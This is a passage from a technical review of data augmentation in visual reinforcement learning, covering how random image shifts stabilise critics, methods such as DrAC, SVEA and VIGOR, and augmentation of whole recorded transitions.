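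They trace the damage to the corrections that the critic's error sends back to the encoder's feature maps. Without shifts, neighbouring cells of a map received very different corrections, and the pattern persisted from one batch to the next. The feature maps also became jagged and, on average, 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Neighbouring cells in DrQ-v2's encoder correspond to places less than 4 pixels apart in the image, so with shifts a cell sometimes processes what its neighbour normally would. Over many examples, this mixes the two cells' corrections, so that +1 and −1 largely cancel while +1 and +1 are unchanged. Shifts would therefore filter out the noise in the corrections and leave most of the useful part.

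### Smoothing without shifting the image

If that account is right, smoothing inside the network should work as well as shifting the image. Cetin and colleagues built a layer that does this, called LIX (local signal mixing). For each cell of a feature map, LIX picks a random offset of at most $S$ cells in each direction and outputs a weighted average of the four cells nearest the offset position. During learning, it spreads the correction to each output value over the same four cells.

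Their full method, A-LIX, also adapts $S$. It measures how jagged the corrections $z$ are with a score that is roughly

$$ND(z) = \text{average over all cells of } \frac{D(z)}{z^2}$$

where $D(z)$ is the expected squared rate of change between a cell and its surroundings. If the score, in a version less sensitive to extreme values, is above a target, $S$ grows. If it is below the target, $S$ shrinks. In practice $S$ fell as the agent learned, quickly on Cheetah Run and later on the less stable Quadruped Run. This resembles switching the shifts off gradually, at a time that depends on the task.

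A-LIX used no image augmentation, yet it averaged 720 points on the twelve medium tasks, compared with 671 for DrQ-v2, and 592 on the humanoid tasks, compared with 478. This is good evidence that an agent can get the benefit of shifts on these tasks without training on shifted images.

Two of the smaller tests complicate the smoothing explanation. Blurring the corrections with a bell-shaped filter, whose width the program adjusted during training, helped, but less than ordinary random shifts did. Cetin and colleagues think the blur also removed useful information. In the Atari game *Crazy Climber*, random shifts beat LIX. The researchers suggest that tolerance of shifts may be useful in its own right there, so they don't claim that smoothing accounts for the whole benefit in every game.

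### Measuring what shifts do to the encoder

Klee, Walters and Platt, in *Understanding the Mechanism behind Data Augmentation’s Success on Image-based RL*, measured directly how an encoder responds to a shifted picture. Let $T$ shift an image $x$, let $F$ be the encoder, and let $T'$ be the corresponding shift of the feature maps, which is half as large if the encoder halves the resolution. They define shift-equivariance as

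$$M_{\text{equ}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{sim}\big(F(T(x)),\, T'(F(x))\big)\Big]$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that are proportional to each other and 0 for two that have nothing in common. The score is high if the features move along with the picture. For shift-invariance, they leave out $T'$:

$$M_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{sim}\big(F(T(x)),\, F(x)\big)\Big]$$

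The invariance score is high if the features stay the same when the image shifts. Klee and colleagues trained SAC agents on Reacher Easy with and without random shifts, then measured equivariance and invariance for shifts of 1 to 4 pixels. At the last of the four convolutional layers, the agents trained with shifts had clearly higher equivariance and much higher invariance.

A smooth feature map can move with the picture and still have almost the same value at each position. Take a row of features with a single spike, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). If it moves one cell to the right, its cosine similarity to the original is 0. A gentle hump, (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, 2), which still has a similarity of about 0.87. The feature maps that Klee and colleagues inspected were smoother in agents trained with shifts, and Cetin and colleagues found the same. Smoothness helps because the layer after the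 encoder has a separate weight for each cell and would otherwise react strongly to a small movement.

Better equivariance doesn't seem to explain the faster learning, though. Klee and colleagues replaced the encoder's coarse first step with a gentler form of downsampling that is known to improve equivariance, and performance hardly changed. Smooth features aren't sufficient either, since blurring the last feature map, or randomly switching off 90 per cent of it during training, matched the results with shifts in only some tasks. The researchers note that smoother features give the network less precise information about where things are. They describe the work as unfinished, and it covers only three tasks.

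### Keeping the ability to learn

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, study a different symptom, the loss of plasticity, which is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Networks can lose it when their targets keep changing, as a critic's targets do. One known factor is that neurons go silent, meaning they output 0 for every picture. A typical neuron outputs 0 whenever its weighted input is negative, and its weights get no correction while it does, so a silent neuron stops learning.

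The researchers compared DrQ-v2 agents with and without shifts, and with and without resets, which periodically give the last few layers new random weights. Resets restore plasticity, so they should help only agents that have lost it. They greatly improved agents trained without shifts, but gave little benefit to agents trained with shifts and sometimes made them worse. Agents with only shifts also did better than agents with only resets. On Cheetah Run, shifts did better than six other remedies, including weight decay and normalisation layers.

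Ma and colleagues then measured the share of neurons that were active in each part of the agent. Shifts made little difference in the encoder and the actor, but in the critic's own layers they raised the share almost to that of a new network. To test whether the encoder was the bottleneck, they replaced it with a network trained on photographs and froze its weights. Shifts still improved learning by a wide margin.

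Timing mattered as much as in Cetin and colleagues' experiment. Switching the shifts off did no harm once the critic had recovered, but switching them on after a long period without them did not rescue the agent. On Walker Run, however, an agent that had gone without shifts for a million steps improved significantly when the researchers switched them on and also added fresh trainable layers to the critic. Evidently, the old critic could no longer learn from the experience in the buffer, even though that experience was still good enough to learn from.

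Shifts don't always preserve plasticity. When Ma and colleagues made four updates per step, eight times DrQ-v2's usual rate, the critic failed to recover its plasticity even with shifts. They got better results by starting at the usual rate and quadrupling it once the share of active neurons stopped rising. On Quadruped Run, this approach scored 784 points, compared with 579 at the usual rate throughout and 417 at the quadrupled rate throughout.

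Kim and colleagues found many nearly inactive neurons in DrQ-v2's network on Dog Stand, a difficult task, even though the agent trained with random shifts. They warn against reading too much into such counts. Another agent, MR.Q, had fewer inactive neurons and more varied features than their own agent, but scored lower. A large share of active neurons may be necessary for fast learning, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

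### Where the accounts agree, and how to separate them

Cetin and colleagues agree with Ma and colleagues that shifts matter most early in training, when the critic's targets are poor, and that the harm starts with how the critic learns. Klee and colleagues didn't study timing, but their smooth feature maps are consistent with what Cetin and colleagues saw. None of the three explanations depends on the agent seeing shifted images later. The accounts may describe one chain of events, in which the critic first fits its own noise and then can't learn anything else.

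Cetin and colleagues attribute the damage to letting the encoder learn, and found that freezing a good encoder removed most of it. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the layers after the encoder, and found that freezing the encoder left a large gap between agents with and without shifts. Smoother corrections to the encoder can't explain that gap, because a frozen encoder receives no corrections. However, the two experiments used different encoders. Cetin and colleagues took theirs from an agent trained on the same task with shifts, so its features were probably already smooth. Ma and colleagues used an encoder trained on photographs, whose features may change abruptly when a cheetah moves by a pixel. Cetin and colleagues also used a small fixed set of transitions, while Ma and colleagues let their agents keep collecting experience.

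A direct test would be to freeze the encoder from an agent trained with shifts, then train new critics online with and without shifted images. The two critics should learn about equally fast if the encoder is the main problem, but the one with shifts should learn faster if the critic's own layers lose plasticity regardless. Another test would be to add resets to A-LIX. If resets no longer help, smoothing must have preserved plasticity as well, and the loss of plasticity looks like a consequence of self-overfitting. The mixed results with blurring suggest that smooth features are at most part of the cause.

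The older idea, generalisation over position, is also worth testing separately. One could switch off the shifts halfway through training, let the agent finish training, and then move its whole picture by 4 pixels. If its score collapsed, it would have been doing well on the original task without being able to tolerate shifts.

### Learning faster is not transfer

Whichever account is right, a higher score after 100,000 steps doesn't measure how well an agent handles an unseen layout. Laskin and colleagues say that the DeepMind Control Suite can't be used to study generalisation, because agents are tested in the environment where they trained. They studied generalisation on Procgen instead, where the benefit of cropping varied from game to game.

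Shifts could even help an agent memorise. In a single maze with the goal always in the same corner, a critic that shifts have stopped from fitting its own noise will learn the value of each cell sooner, and the agent will learn the route in fewer episodes. Like the layout agent on the small grid, the agent may still fail when the goal moves.

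## Which augmentations help on unseen levels and changed scenes, and which hurt

Whether an augmentation helps an agent outside its training environment depends on what is different there. A new Procgen level has a new layout and often a new background. The usual tests on simulated robots change only the image, by altering the colours, background, lighting or camera position. Some augmentations raise the score on one kind of test and lower it on the other.

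### Why altered frames distort PPO's updates

PPO makes several updates from the same batch of experience. Because the policy changes along the way, PPO weights each recorded action $a$ in state $s$ by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

RAD alters the frames before training and changes nothing else, so the numerator of the ratio becomes $\pi_\theta(a|f(s))$, where $f(s)$ is the altered frame. As Raileanu and colleagues point out, the ratio then compares the policy on two different inputs. Before the first update the policy is still the old one, so the ratio should be 1. But suppose the network gives "right" a probability of 0.4 in the original frame and 0.8 in the altered one. The ratio is then 2, although the agent has learned nothing yet. PPO usually stops reinforcing a good action once the ratio passes 1.2, so this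 frame contributes nothing to the policy update if "right" turned out well, and has twice its normal weight if "right" turned out badly.

Using the altered frame in both the numerator and the denominator brings the fraction back to 1 but causes another error. The agent chose its action from the original frame, where it picks "right" 40 per cent of the time, but the formula would treat the action as if the agent picked it 80 per cent of the time.

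Raileanu and colleagues' repair, DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic), computes the PPO objective on the original frames only and subtracts two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(s))\big], \quad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 only when they are identical. If the agent has two actions and the probability of "right" is 0.4 in one frame and 0.8 in the other, $G_\pi$ is about 0.38. If the critic values the two frames at 6 and 5, $G_V$ is 1. The program corrects only the outputs for the altered frame, moving them toward the outputs for the original.

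The right augmentation differs between games, so the researchers also let a bandit algorithm choose one. Before update $t$, it takes the augmentation with the highest value of

$$\bar R(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(f)}}$$

Here $\bar R(f)$ is the average return after the last ten updates that used $f$, and $N(f)$ is the number of times the bandit has chosen $f$. The second term leads the bandit to retry augmentations it has rarely chosen.

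### Results in sixteen games

Raileanu and colleagues tested eight augmentations by training agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. The one they call "crop" is a random shift of the image by up to 12 pixels, almost a fifth of its width. The table shows the average return over the 16 games as a percentage of PPO's.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
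| Best augmentation for each game, fed straight to PPO | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC, augmentation chosen by the bandit | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| DrAC, random shifts in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, a random choice of augmentation each time | 99.5 | 103.4 |

The researchers picked the "best" augmentations by their scores on the test levels, which inflates the results in two of the rows. The bandit did as well using only training returns. Shifts alone account for about four fifths of the bandit's gain on unseen levels. Both penalties matter, since the score was 126.6 per cent with only the policy penalty and 115.4 per cent with only the value penalty.

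Feeding altered frames directly to PPO hurt performance surprisingly little when the augmentation suited the game. With greyscale and random convolution in *Chaser*, *Miner* and *Starpilot*, however, agents trained this way did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat plain PPO. This is probably because PPO's probability ratio stays near 1 if the network responds similarly to the original and altered frames, which is more likely after a shift than after a complete change of colours.

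Large gains in a few games raise the average. The median improvement was only 18.5 per cent with either the bandit or the best augmentation. The next table gives scores on training and unseen levels for half of the games.

| Game | Best augmentation | PPO | DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bigfish* | Random shift | 8.9 / 4.0 | 13.1 / 8.7 |
| *Plunder* | Random shift | 6.0 / 5.0 | 9.9 / 9.5 |
| *Heist* | Random shift | 7.1 / 2.4 | 6.8 / 4.0 |
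| *Maze* | Random shift | 9.1 / 5.7 | 8.3 / 6.6 |
| *Climber* | Colour jitter | 8.4 / 5.7 | 9.9 / 7.1 |
| *Jumper* | Random convolution | 8.3 / 5.8 | 9.1 / 6.6 |
| *Caveflyer* | Rotation | 6.8 / 5.1 | 8.2 / 6.3 |
| *Bossfight* | Flip | 8.5 / 7.7 | 8.2 / 7.5 |

Shifts also did best in *Starpilot*, *Fruitbot*, *Chaser*, *Dodgeball* and *Leaper*, for a total of nine games. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, also did best in *Ninja* and *Miner*, and random convolution did best in *Coinrun*. Rotation makes sense in *Caveflyer* because the player steers the ship by turning and thrusting, so the correct action stays the same when the picture is rotated. None of the eight augmentations helped in *Bossfight*, and the gains in *Coinrun* and *Leaper* were smaller than the variation between runs.

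In *Bigfish* the training score rose by 4.2 points and the test score by 4.7, so the gap between them hardly changed and most of the benefit seems to come from better learning. In *Heist* and *Maze* the training score fell slightly while the test score rose, as we would expect if the agent memorised less. DrAC's score of 4.0 in *Heist* is still not far above the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play, though.

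### Mirrored controls and missing keys

Penalties like DrAC's assume that augmentation leaves the best action unchanged, and they can hurt when it doesn't. For example, an agent might have to reach a coin that appears equally often to its left and to its right, and move towards it with probability 0.9. Mirroring a frame with the coin on the right puts the coin on the left, so the probability of moving right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the policy penalty for this nearly perfect agent is about 1.76. The penalty is zero only if the agent is equally likely to move right in both frames, and any such policy goes the wrong way half the time.

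The value penalty does no harm here, because a coin on the left is worth as much as a coin on the right. Swapping the actions "left" and "right" in the mirrored copy, as on the small grid, would make the policy penalty harmless too. Without the swap, the policy penalty conflicts with the reward, and the outcome depends on the weight $\alpha$.

Cropping can hide something the agent needs. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ko and Ok, 2022) uses a crop that keeps a random rectangle of the frame and blanks out the rest. Two *Heist* frames might differ only in whether the key is to the left or right of the agent. If the crop removes the key from both, the frames become identical, but the network is still trained to give "left" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Its best option is to answer 0.5 for both, which leaves a penalty of about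 0.37 on each frame however long it trains.

This conflict is milder than the mirrored one because the agent never meets a blanked frame while playing, whereas the mirrored frame is a real situation in the game. A network could learn a compromise response to blanked frames and still walk to the key whenever it sees one. But blanked and intact frames train the same weights, so training on frames that hide the key can weaken the agent's response to visible keys. When Ko and Ok trained PPO directly on their cropped frames in six games, the average training score fell to 28 per cent of plain PPO's.

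### New backgrounds and new levels

Ko and Ok also separated the effects of new backgrounds and new levels, which Procgen's standard test mixes. They trained agents on 200 levels with a single background, then tested them on the training levels with new backgrounds and, separately, on new levels.

They compared DrAC with a method of their own that stores a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and trains the network to reproduce the copy's answers on both versions of each frame:

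$$L = \text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big] + \text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(s))\big]$$

Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. The first term preserves what the agent has already learned. DrAC's penalties have no such term, so they are unsafe to use without the reward. A network that gave the same output for every image would reduce them to zero, and the reward counteracts this. Distillation can run between PPO updates or after reinforcement learning has finished. In the table, 1.00 is plain PPO's score on the same test.

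| Augmentation | Test | DrAC | Distillation during training | Distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | Training levels | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| | New backgrounds | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.11 |
| | New levels | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Colour jitter | Training levels | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | New backgrounds | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| | New levels | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Crop | Training levels | 1.08 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
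| | New backgrounds | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | New levels | 1.52 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Random convolution roughly doubled scores on new backgrounds and lowered them on new levels, whichever method applied it. The crop raised scores on new levels and lowered them on new backgrounds. The colour results come from seven games and the crop results from six, with only *Heist* and *Maze* in both sets, so the crop's 1.80 and random convolution's 0.70 aren't directly comparable. Each augmentation's scores on new levels and new backgrounds can be compared with each other, because both tests used the same games.

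This also helps explain why colour changes worked best in several games in Raileanu and colleagues' comparison. Their test levels had varied backgrounds, so an agent could score higher by ignoring colour, even if it was no better at new layouts.

### Early, late or afterwards

The best time to augment depends on whether the augmentation also helps the agent learn its training levels. Ko and Ok applied their crop during the first 5 million of 25 million steps, the last 5 million, or throughout. In *Chaser*, cropping throughout gave the best scores in both training and testing. Agents trained with the crop only at the start learned faster for a while, but afterwards their responses to original and cropped frames became less similar again.

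In *Heist*, the crop slightly disrupted training, but the test score began to rise as soon as the researchers switched it on, even at the end of training. When they used the crop only at the start, the test score stopped improving once they switched it off. In this game it is better for the agent to learn to play first and add the invariance afterwards, which took only half a million steps.

This is consistent with the results of Cetin and colleagues, whose agents kept improving after the researchers turned off random shifts. They measured return in the training environment, where the agents didn't need to keep tolerating shifted images. An agent that will face changed images later does need to keep that tolerance, and Ko and Ok found that further reinforcement learning can erode it.

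The difference is larger when several augmentations are used together. With colour changes and crops combined, DrAC's training score in *Heist* was 3.53, against 9.20 for plain PPO. Distillation afterwards kept the training score at 9.14 and raised the score on new levels from 4.13 to 5.05, although that gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

Ko and Ok's bandit, unlike Raileanu and colleagues', can choose not to augment. In *Heist* it mostly chose no augmentation, and in *Chaser* it chose the crop. A bandit that selects by training returns cannot detect an augmentation that helps only on unseen levels, so Ko and Ok distil all of the augmentations into the agent at the end, whatever the bandit chose. In *Heist* the combination scored 9.45 on the training levels, 7.86 on new backgrounds and 5.74 on new levels.

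### Strong augmentations and the critic's target

Researchers call random convolution a strong augmentation because it changes almost every pixel. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) presented an early version in *Network Randomization*. They put a layer with random weights in front of the agent's network and redrew the weights at every training iteration. One time in ten they left the picture unchanged, because training only on randomised pictures was too hard. An extra loss trained the network to produce similar internal features for the original and randomised pictures. At test time the agent averaged its action probabilities over ten randomised versions of what it saw.

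Lee and colleagues trained agents on one level of *CoinRun* and then changed only the background. Plain PPO solved the changed level 34.6 per cent of the time, PPO with colour jitter 43.1 per cent, and their method 78.1 per cent. Dropout and weight penalties didn't help. When Raileanu and colleagues ran the same method on Procgen with its recommended settings, it averaged only 78 per cent of PPO's score on unseen levels. It did slightly better than PPO in *CoinRun*, for which those settings were chosen, but in *Bigfish* it scored 0.6 and PPO scored 4.0.

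Another strong augmentation, random overlay, blends each frame with an unrelated photograph, often in equal parts. In an equal blend, a black pixel (brightness 0) combined with a photograph pixel of brightness 200 becomes 100. The agent's body is still visible, as if seen through a reflection in a window.

Such changes make training harder for agents that learn action values, because the critic's own estimates are used to compute its targets. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify two problems. First, overlaying a random photograph on the next state makes the target depend on the photograph. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the critic values the same next state at 40 under one photograph and 60 under another, the targets for a single recorded step are 40.6 and 60.4. Second, heavily altered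 images produce large errors, which can dominate the updates and worsen the critic's estimates for unaltered images too.

Their method, SVEA, confines the strong augmentation to the current state. The target $y$ comes from the next state without it, and the critic has to predict $y$ from both versions of the current state:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(f(s),a) - y\big)^2$$

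The actor trains only on pictures without the strong augmentation, but it shares the critic's encoder and so benefits indirectly. As in DrAC, the less altered picture supplies the answer. (All pictures still receive the ordinary random shift.)

Hansen and colleagues trained agents on five DeepMind tasks with one appearance and tested them with random colours or video backgrounds. The table shows averages over the five tasks.

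| Training | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts only (DrQ) | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolution and overlays worked equally well against new colours, but overlays worked much better against videos, which they resemble. On Walker Walk with videos, random convolution did worse than shifts alone, scoring 612 against 682.

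Results depend on the learning method as well as the augmentation. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a cube to a mark, DrQ succeeded in 76 per cent of training episodes and 26 per cent of tests with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Adding random convolution to both sides of DrQ's update reduced these rates to 13 and 12 per cent. SVEA succeeded in 72 per cent of training episodes and 48 per cent of tests.

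### World models and the tests of 2026

Strong augmentation can harm an agent that plans with a world model even more. Such an agent turns the picture into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts later latent states from it. If a new background distorts the first latent state, the error carries into each later prediction.

*Dream to Generalize* (2023) trains its world model to match the latent states of images overlaid with other pictures to those of images that are only shifted. Over six DeepMind tasks with videos in the background, it averaged 560 points, compared with 60 for Dreamer, the agent it builds on. With a harder set of videos, it averaged 509 and Dreamer 52.

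Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, give half of each training batch only random shifts and add overlays to the other half. The model has to predict, from either half, the latent state of the next frame with a shift but no overlay:

$$L = \big\lVert d(z_t, a_t) - z^{\text{shift}}_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the prediction network and $z_t$ is the latent state from either kind of picture. Another loss keeps the encodings of the two kinds of picture close together. The researchers tested agents under seven changes: body colour, background colour, background videos, camera position, and the light's position, colour and movement. The table gives average scores on six DeepMind tasks and four robot arm tasks, such as opening a door.

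| Agent | Strong augmentation | DeepMind tasks | Robot arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | None | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | Yes | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Masks parts of the image's frequency spectrum | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 (world model) | None | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 (world model) | None | 635 | 64 |
| *Dream to Generalize* | Overlay | 624 | 54 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | Overlay on half the batch | 768 | 98 |
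| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | Overlay on half the batch | 778 | 132 |

Across this wider range of changes, *Dream to Generalize* lost its advantage and scored slightly below DreamerV3, a newer model with no strong augmentation. Overlaying every picture also worked badly. On two DeepMind tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 399 with overlays on the whole batch and no shifts, 690 with shifts alone and 823 with VIGOR's split. On two of the robot arm tasks, where the visual changes were more severe, overlays alone scored higher than shifts alone (149 against 113), but the split still scored highest, at 238.

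*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the encoding in two. One part should describe what matters for the task and the other the picture's style, and the agent acts only on the task part. To enforce the split, the method trains the network to rebuild the original picture's full encoding from the task part of an altered version and the style part of the original. The task part must also predict what the next state will look like after the agent's action, a requirement that should keep out details such as shadows. The method alters training pictures with either random convolution or an overlay, chosen with equal probability.

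This method was the best of ten in 9 of 15 combinations of task and visual change. Over the five tasks, it averaged 924 with new colours, 900 with the easier videos and 703 with the harder ones. SVEA fell from 848 on the easier videos to 470 on the harder ones. But SGQN, an older method that learns to mask irrelevant pixels, did better on the harder videos, with an average of 748.

When Park and colleagues rotated the camera, scores dropped sharply for all the methods they tested, and no agent remained reliable. Rotation changes the apparent shape of the body and which parts hide others, whereas shifts and overlays leave shapes unchanged.

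### Pictures change more often than layouts

Few of these results provide evidence about agents that have memorised object positions, because most of the tests either keep those positions the same as in training or vary them only as much as training did.

| Test | What is new | New layout? |
|---|---|---|
| Raileanu and colleagues, Procgen | Levels, with varied backgrounds | Yes |
| Ko and Ok, new levels | Levels | Yes |
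| Ko and Ok, new backgrounds | Background | No |
| Lee and colleagues, one *CoinRun* level | Background | No |
| Hansen and colleagues, DeepMind tasks | Colours or video backgrounds | No |
| Hansen and colleagues, robot arm | Colours, lighting, background, camera | No, positions are random in training too |
| Wang and colleagues | Colours, textures, video backgrounds | No |
| Park and colleagues | Colours, lighting, video backgrounds, camera | No |

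Like the object channels that Blüml and colleagues tested, random convolution and overlays discourage reliance on colour and texture but leave every object in place. The table of positions in the five-column corridor would still give the right answer on every recoloured copy, as long as the network's filters could still locate the agent. The network may even rely more on position once colour and texture are no longer reliable cues.

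One could test this by training VIGOR's robot arm with the cube always in the same spot. If the arm then handled new wallpaper and lighting but still closed its gripper on the old spot after the cube was moved, it would have become robust to changed scenes without learning to locate the cube.

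## Augmenting whole transitions and widening the states an agent visits

Shifting or recolouring an image doesn't change where the objects in it are relative to each other, so neither gives an agent practice with a goal in a new position relative to its own. A program can supply some of that practice by editing the agent's recorded transitions to move one object and keep the rest of the record consistent with that change. The agent can also get practice in unusual positions by leaving its usual route during training.

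### Steps the environment could produce

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, study augmentation that may change every part of a recorded transition. They call a transition valid if

$$p(s'|s,a) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r = r(s,a)$$

where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability density of reaching $s'$. The next state must be a possible result of the action, and the reward must be the one the environment would give. An augmentation is dynamics-invariant if it turns valid transitions only into valid transitions. Cropped or recoloured images don't qualify, because the environment never shows them.

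This requirement is weaker than the symmetry conditions for a legitimate shift, which also fix the probabilities. Suppose an agent slips on half of its steps on ice and on one step in a hundred on firm ground. A slip copied from ice to firm ground is still valid, because slips do happen there. But if the program makes many such copies, the network will learn that firm ground is slippery. This problem doesn't arise in an environment without randomness.

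Corrado and Hanna keep real and altered transitions in separate replay buffers:

```
for each step in the environment:
    add the real transition to the real buffer
    repeat m times:
        add an altered copy to the augmented buffer
    if an update is due:
        draw b transitions from the real buffer
        draw α × b transitions from the augmented buffer
        update the policy and the values on both sets
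```

With two buffers, the researchers can set the share of altered data in each update. The share matters because agents often learn badly when most of their data doesn't come from their own behaviour. The learning algorithm must be able to use experience that its current policy didn't produce, so PPO is unsuitable.

### Moving the agent and leaving the goal

Their simplest task, Goal2D, takes place in a square with coordinates from −1 to 1. At each step the agent chooses a direction and a distance of up to 0.05. It earns 1 when it is within 0.05 of the goal and −0.1 otherwise. The program can take any recorded step and move the agent to a random point, as in this example:

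| | Recorded step | Copy, agent moved by (0.33, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | (0.60, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.10) |
| Agent before the step | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.53, 0.10) |
| Action | 0.05 to the right | 0.05 to the right |
| Agent after the step | (0.25, 0.10) | (0.58, 0.10) |
| Distance to the goal after the step | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Reward | −0.1 | 1 |

The program adds the same displacement to the agent's position before and after the step, then recalculates the reward, because keeping the old reward would make the copied transition invalid.

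A random coordinate shift would have moved the goal as well and left the distance at 0.35. Here the distance changes, so the copy contains a relative position that the recorded step didn't. Moving right might be a poor choice at the new point, but this does no harm because the learner estimates the action's value from the reward and the next state, without assuming that the action was right.

Now add a thin wall at $x = 0.40$, running from $y = 0$ to $y = 0.30$, and copy the same step to four other starting points:

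| Agent before the step | Calculated position after it | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.10) | (0.35, 0.10) | Yes, the agent stops short of the wall |
| (0.37, 0.10) | (0.42, 0.10) | No, the agent would pass through the wall |
| (0.37, 0.50) | (0.42, 0.50) | Yes, the agent passes above the wall |
| (0.45, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.10) | Yes, the agent is already past the wall |

For this step, the bad starting points form a strip 0.05 wide and 0.30 high. The strip covers only about 0.4 per cent of the square, but it lies exactly where the agent has to learn that the wall is solid. Conversely, if the agent bumped into the wall and stayed put, it would wrongly learn from a copy of that step in open space that moving right has no effect there. The program therefore has to check every copy against a map of the walls and discard or correct the bad ones.

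Augmented transitions are sometimes invalid for less obvious reasons. Corrado and Hanna wanted to mirror the steps of Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs, by swapping left and right. But the simulator's settings gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, apparently by mistake, so they had to correct the settings before the mirrored steps would be valid.

### Coverage, reward and reuse

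Corrado and Hanna compared altered copies of transitions with extra real experience in Goal2D, averaging over 50 runs of each kind. Agents that doubled their data with copies in which their position was changed learned almost as fast as agents with eight times as much real data. Extra real data comes from the same policy, so it tends to cover the same routes, while the altered copies can place the agent anywhere in the square.

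They then tested four tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a cube to a goal, sliding a puck, picking up and placing a cube, and turning a cube to a set orientation. The augmentation replaced the goal with a random new one and recomputed the reward. This clearly beat using no extra data, and it doubled the speed of learning in the pushing task. But an equal amount of extra real data generally worked as well or better. One reason may be that the copies changed only the goal, so they contained no new movements of the arm or the object.

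Relocating the agent or an object covers more combinations of states and actions, and it sometimes puts the agent or object at the goal, which creates extra rewards. To separate these two effects, the researchers tested copies that never contained a success, then varied the share of copies that did.

| Task | Copies without any successes | Effect of adding successes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal2D | Better than no copies, worse than ordinary relocation | 1% helps a lot, 10% slightly more |
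| Push | Better than no copies, worse than ordinary relabelling | 5% works best |
| Slide | As good as ordinary relabelling | Little effect |
| Pick and place | As good as ordinary relabelling | 5% works best of the shares tried |
| Flip | As good as ordinary relabelling | Little effect |

In three of the five tasks, coverage alone accounted for the benefit. In the other two, the largest shares of successes slowed learning, probably because they distorted the learner's estimate of how often its actions succeed. Corrado and Hanna advise designers to prioritise coverage.

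Agents also learned better in all four robot tasks when the researchers generated more altered copies per real step, so that each copy was used in fewer updates. The mixture of real and altered data in each update stayed the same. In pick and place, the agent learned nothing with one update for every two new copies, but reached a success rate of 100 per cent with one update for every sixteen. The extra copies required no additional steps in the environment.

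These results measure how much experience an agent needs to learn its training task. Separate experiments tested generalisation. In pushing, sliding, and pick-and-place tasks, agents trained on goals from one quarter of the usual area and were tested on goals from the whole area. Copies that increased coverage raised the success rate, while extra successes made little difference. Reusing copies less often again helped. In the Goal2D version, copies of which 5 per cent were successes did better than eight times as much real data.

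The strength of this evidence for transfer depends on where the replacement goals came from. If the program drew them from the whole area, the agents had already trained on the test goals, and the augmentation had in effect removed the gap between training and testing. If it drew them only from the training quarter, the agents had learned something that also worked outside that quarter. The agents did not face a new arrangement of obstacles in either case.

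### Relabelled goals and recombined objects

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes an attempt that missed its goal and relabels it with another goal, typically a place the agent did reach. If an arm was supposed to push a cube to point A but pushed it to point B, the same movements are a demonstration of how to reach B. The relabelled steps are valid as long as the goal doesn't affect how things move.

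CoDA (counterfactual data augmentation), introduced by Pitis and colleagues in 2020, combines parts of different transitions. When a gripper isn't touching a block, the movement of one doesn't affect the other. CoDA can therefore take the gripper's movement from one recording and the block's position from another, as long as the two don't touch in the combined scene either. This creates new relative positions from real movements, so it counters memorised arrangements more directly than moving the whole scene does.

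### New approaches to the same grasp

Recorded contact between a gripper and an object is hard to alter because the outcome depends on friction and on exactly where the fingers close. A block may end up in the gripper, slip away or stay where it is. Lin, Rojas and Au (2025), in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, avoid this problem by altering only the approach in each recording and leaving the contact phase unchanged.

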